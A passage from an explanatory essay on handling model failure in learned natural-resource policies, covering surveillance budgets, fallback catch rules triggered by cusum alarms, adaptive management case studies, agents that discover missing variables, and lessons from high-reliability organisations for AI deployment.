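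Wintle and colleagues then worked out when surveillance is worth the money. Let R be the gain from solving the known problem, C the cost of an undetected surprise and f the chance that a surprise occurs. Targeted monitoring has a chance q₁ of delivering the gain and a chance p₁ of detecting the surprise, and surveillance has chances q₂ and p₂. If the whole budget must go to one of them, surveillance is better when

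p₂ − p₁ > (R / fC) × (q₁ − q₂)

Suppose a better estimate of r would be worth 100 tonnes to the small fishery over 30 years. Under the fixed quota, the fishery loses 1,723 tonnes over the same period if the unseen predator is present. The manager guesses that such a surprise has a 20% chance of occurring, so fC is 345 tonnes. If targeted monitoring is 60 percentage points more likely than surveillance to deliver the better estimate, surveillance has to be at least 17 points more likely to detect the surprise to match that benefit.

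An agency can also divide its budget between targeted monitoring and surveillance. In the paper's example, managers look after 200 colonies of a threatened insect and have $100,000 for monitoring. Successfully managing the known threats adds ten colonies, while an unforeseen disaster, which has a 1% chance of happening, destroys 100. The best plan is to spend 57% of the money on targeted monitoring and the rest on surveillance, which is worth paying for only if the budget exceeds about $70,000.

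That example is weaker support for surveillance than it looks. The expected loss from a disaster is one colony, and even the full budget gives surveillance about a 5% chance of detecting it, so detection is worth about 0.05 colonies. Surveillance gets 43% of the money mainly because it has up to a 30% chance of helping with the known threats, while extra spending on targeted monitoring no longer helps. The unknown threat would matter more if the disaster were larger or easier to detect.

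Nobody knows f, C or the chance of detection for an unidentified threat. Wintle and colleagues argue that an agency can still estimate f to within a factor of ten by counting how often it has had to pay for urgent, unplanned action. The chance of detection is harder to estimate. They suggest looking at how long past surprises, such as new diseases, went unnoticed under different amounts of monitoring.

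### Switching to a fallback rule

A warning that a model has failed is useful only if someone acts on it. *Exceptional Circumstances* (Valero, Maunder and Aires-da-Silva, 2025) includes a flowchart of the steps for responding to such warnings in the southern bluefin tuna fishery. Scientists review the indicators every year. If they find exceptional circumstances, they decide whether these are severe enough to require immediate action on the catch limit. If so, they do not apply the procedure's limit and advise on a different one. The flowchart does not specify what the new limit should be, so people have to work that out while the stock may be falling.

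A fallback rule is a simple, cautious rule, chosen in advance, that takes over when the alarm shows that the learned policy's model has failed. In the small fishery, suppose constant escapement of 500 tonnes replaces the fixed quota when the cusum passes 3, in year 7. The fishery closes for two years, lands 14 tonnes in the third, and yields 75 tonnes a year after that. The total catch over 30 years is about 2,210 tonnes, compared with 1,277 if nobody reacts.

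Waiting until the cusum passes 4, in year 10, lowers the total only to about 2,100 tonnes, because even a stock of 182 tonnes can recover. But if there were a mating threshold at 200 tonnes, the same three-year delay would lose the stock. The main reason to react early is that the manager doesn't know whether such a threshold exists.

False alarms may do less harm than they seem to. Suppose the model is right, but a false alarm puts the fleet on a 10% harvest rate for five years. The fleet lands 206 tonnes less than it would have, but the stock ends up 185 tonnes larger, so most of the missing catch is still in the sea. The fleet and the processing plants still have to get through five lean years, and in other settings a false alarm could mean losing an opportunity for good, such as the only season in which a forest can be replanted. The manager can set a low alarm threshold where caution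 does little harm, but if caution would be very harmful, a first alarm might lead only to an extra survey.

The fallback must not depend on whatever has failed. If the survey overestimates the stock, a 10% harvest rate based on the same survey will also take too many fish. A closed area or a low cap on fishing days would be safer. The fallback also needs conditions for ending it. Otherwise the manager may go back to the old policy as soon as the stock recovers, even though the predator is still there.

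### Adaptive management and its record

While the fallback is running, the manager can try to find out what is wrong. Adaptive management, an idea from the 1970s, means managing a system while using the results to update beliefs about competing models. Some programmes choose actions partly for what they will reveal, while others learn from the results of actions chosen for other reasons.

*Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes three American examples, all of the second kind. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting rules this way since 1995 and has changed the weights on its models substantially. But the population model is becoming less useful because it omits climate change. On the Tallapoosa River, in the southeast, scientists spent nearly a decade adjusting the flow from a hydropower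 dam to suit fish, boaters and the power company. To make the calculation possible, they reduced the river to three states and four flow patterns, and people still disagree about which pattern is best. In Delaware Bay, where migrating shorebirds feed on horseshoe crab eggs, the proposed plans for the crab harvest compare only two models.

Agencies in these examples have kept such programmes going for years, and the duck managers, at least, have learned from theirs. But the examples don't show that the programmes produced better results than an ordinary cautious rule would have. Chapman and colleagues add that many agencies use the term for experienced managers adjusting by judgement, and that staff turnover and shifting goals can disrupt the work.

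The updating also compares only the models on the list. Suppose the manager of the small fishery starts with equal confidence in an r of 0.4 and an r of 0.5, but the predator has lowered r to 0.3. Growth of about 75 tonnes is unlikely if r is 0.4 and even less likely if r is 0.5. After three years, the manager is about 99% confident in 0.4, which is wrong. The manager therefore also needs an alarm based on forecast errors, which can show that every model on the list is failing.

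Choosing what to measure can speed up learning. In *Efficient Use of Information in Adaptive Management*, Fackler, Pacifici and colleagues (2014) studied golden eagles in Denali National Park, where managers wanted to know whether hikers disturb nesting birds. A standard method would update its models using the number of nest sites occupied the following year. But a pair reoccupies its site about 95% of the time whether or not it raised young. If all 25 sites were occupied and open to hikers, the predictions of the no-disturbance and strong-disturbance models would differ by only 0.05 occupied sites the next year, but by 3.5 successful nests in the current year. Counting successful nests is therefore a much faster way to distinguish the models, and it works because managers already suspected that hikers might disturb the birds.

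### Adding a variable the model lacked

Some researchers have designed agents that can discover gaps in their description of a problem. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Joseph Halpern, Nan Rong and Ashutosh Saxena, 2010) extends the Markov decision process to an agent that doesn't know all its possible actions. The agent has a special action, "explore", which may reveal a new one. Whether it can learn to act almost as well as possible depends on how quickly its chance of a discovery on search t, D(t), falls with each failed search. It can if the sum of all the D(t) is infinite, but otherwise it may never discover some of its possible actions.

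Suppose a fishery agency searches once a year for a management option it has overlooked, such as a new kind of net, and D(t) is the chance that the search in year t finds it if all earlier searches failed. If D(t) is 1/(t + 1), the chance of still not having found it after 30 years is 1/31, or about 3%, and keeps falling toward zero. If D(t) is 1/(t + 1)², that chance is still 52% after 30 years and never falls below 50%. In practice nobody knows D(t), so a long run of failed searches does not show that there is nothing left to find.

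*Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that can discover variables missing from its model. It learns from its own trials and from an expert, who gives advice when the agent has been doing badly. In the small fishery, suppose the agent knows only the size of the stock. The expert recommends a catch of 110 tonnes one year and 50 tonnes another, though the stock is 500 tonnes in both years. No rule based on stock size alone can agree with both recommendations, so the agent's model must be missing a variable. The agent asks what it is, learns that the first year was warm and the second cold, and adds temperature to its model.

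Innes and Lascarides proved that their agent eventually learns the best behaviour, even if it starts out unaware of critical variables. In their experiments, it learned faster when it kept what it already knew after each discovery instead of starting again. The proof relies on an expert who knows the missing variables. The method therefore helps when somebody knows what the model lacks, as in much of the northern cod case, but not when nobody has thought of the mechanism.

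The agent also needs data on the new variable. If the agency has 40 years of unused water temperature records, it can estimate the effect of temperature at once. Otherwise it may have to collect data for decades first, which is a further argument for surveillance. Dietterich counts repairs that require new variables and new sensors among the harder ones, and says that people currently do all the work of noticing and correcting for such disturbances.

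### What people have to do

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers studied how the organisations running nuclear power stations, aircraft carriers and electricity grids did this, and called them high-reliability organisations. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) applies these findings to AI.

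Staff in these organisations assume that the system can fail in ways they have not yet seen. They report anomalies and near misses, and treat a long period without problems as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. In a fishery, a near miss might be a year in which an unusually large generation of young fish happened to save an overfished stock, making the catch limit appear to have worked. Dietterich's 2024 talk gives a similar example, in which a pedestrian jumps clear of a self-driving car and the car records that it kept a safe distance.

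They also resist settling on one explanation too soon, and hire people with different training so that someone questions the usual explanation. Northern cod is a current test of this habit, since analysts have set aside the recent tagging data they can't explain. That may be reasonable for this year's assessment, as long as someone keeps investigating.

In these organisations, anyone may also raise an alarm and stop work, and reports of anomalies go to everyone so that they might reach someone who understands them. An agency that uses a learned policy could give fishers and field biologists, some of whom foresaw the northern cod collapse, a formal way to trigger a review, even when the cusum is low.

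The studies looked mainly at organisations that had already succeeded, so they can't establish that these habits prevent accidents. Power station operators also get constant feedback, whereas a fishery agency gets one survey a year and may not learn of a mistake for a decade. However, the agency has months to investigate an alarm. Dietterich thinks nobody should use AI where the people around it have no chance to handle its errors. Across 15 deployments of face recognition, the South Wales police identified 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of the alerts were wrong. An officer facing someone who may be armed can't check such an alert the way control-room staff can.

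Dietterich also suggests that AI systems should monitor their human teams for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations. A program could detect that managers had overridden five alarms in a row. But halting a fishery puts people out of work, so an agency would need to decide beforehand who can restart it and on what evidence.

High-reliability teams also practise for surprises. A fishery agency could do this by having an outsider hide a mechanism in the simulator and timing how long staff take to notice it, switch to the fallback and find the cause. In a 2024 talk, Dietterich adds that designers should keep the whole design process on standby for revision. For a policy meant to last 30 years, that means paying to maintain the simulator and the training code, and to train successors for the people who understand them.
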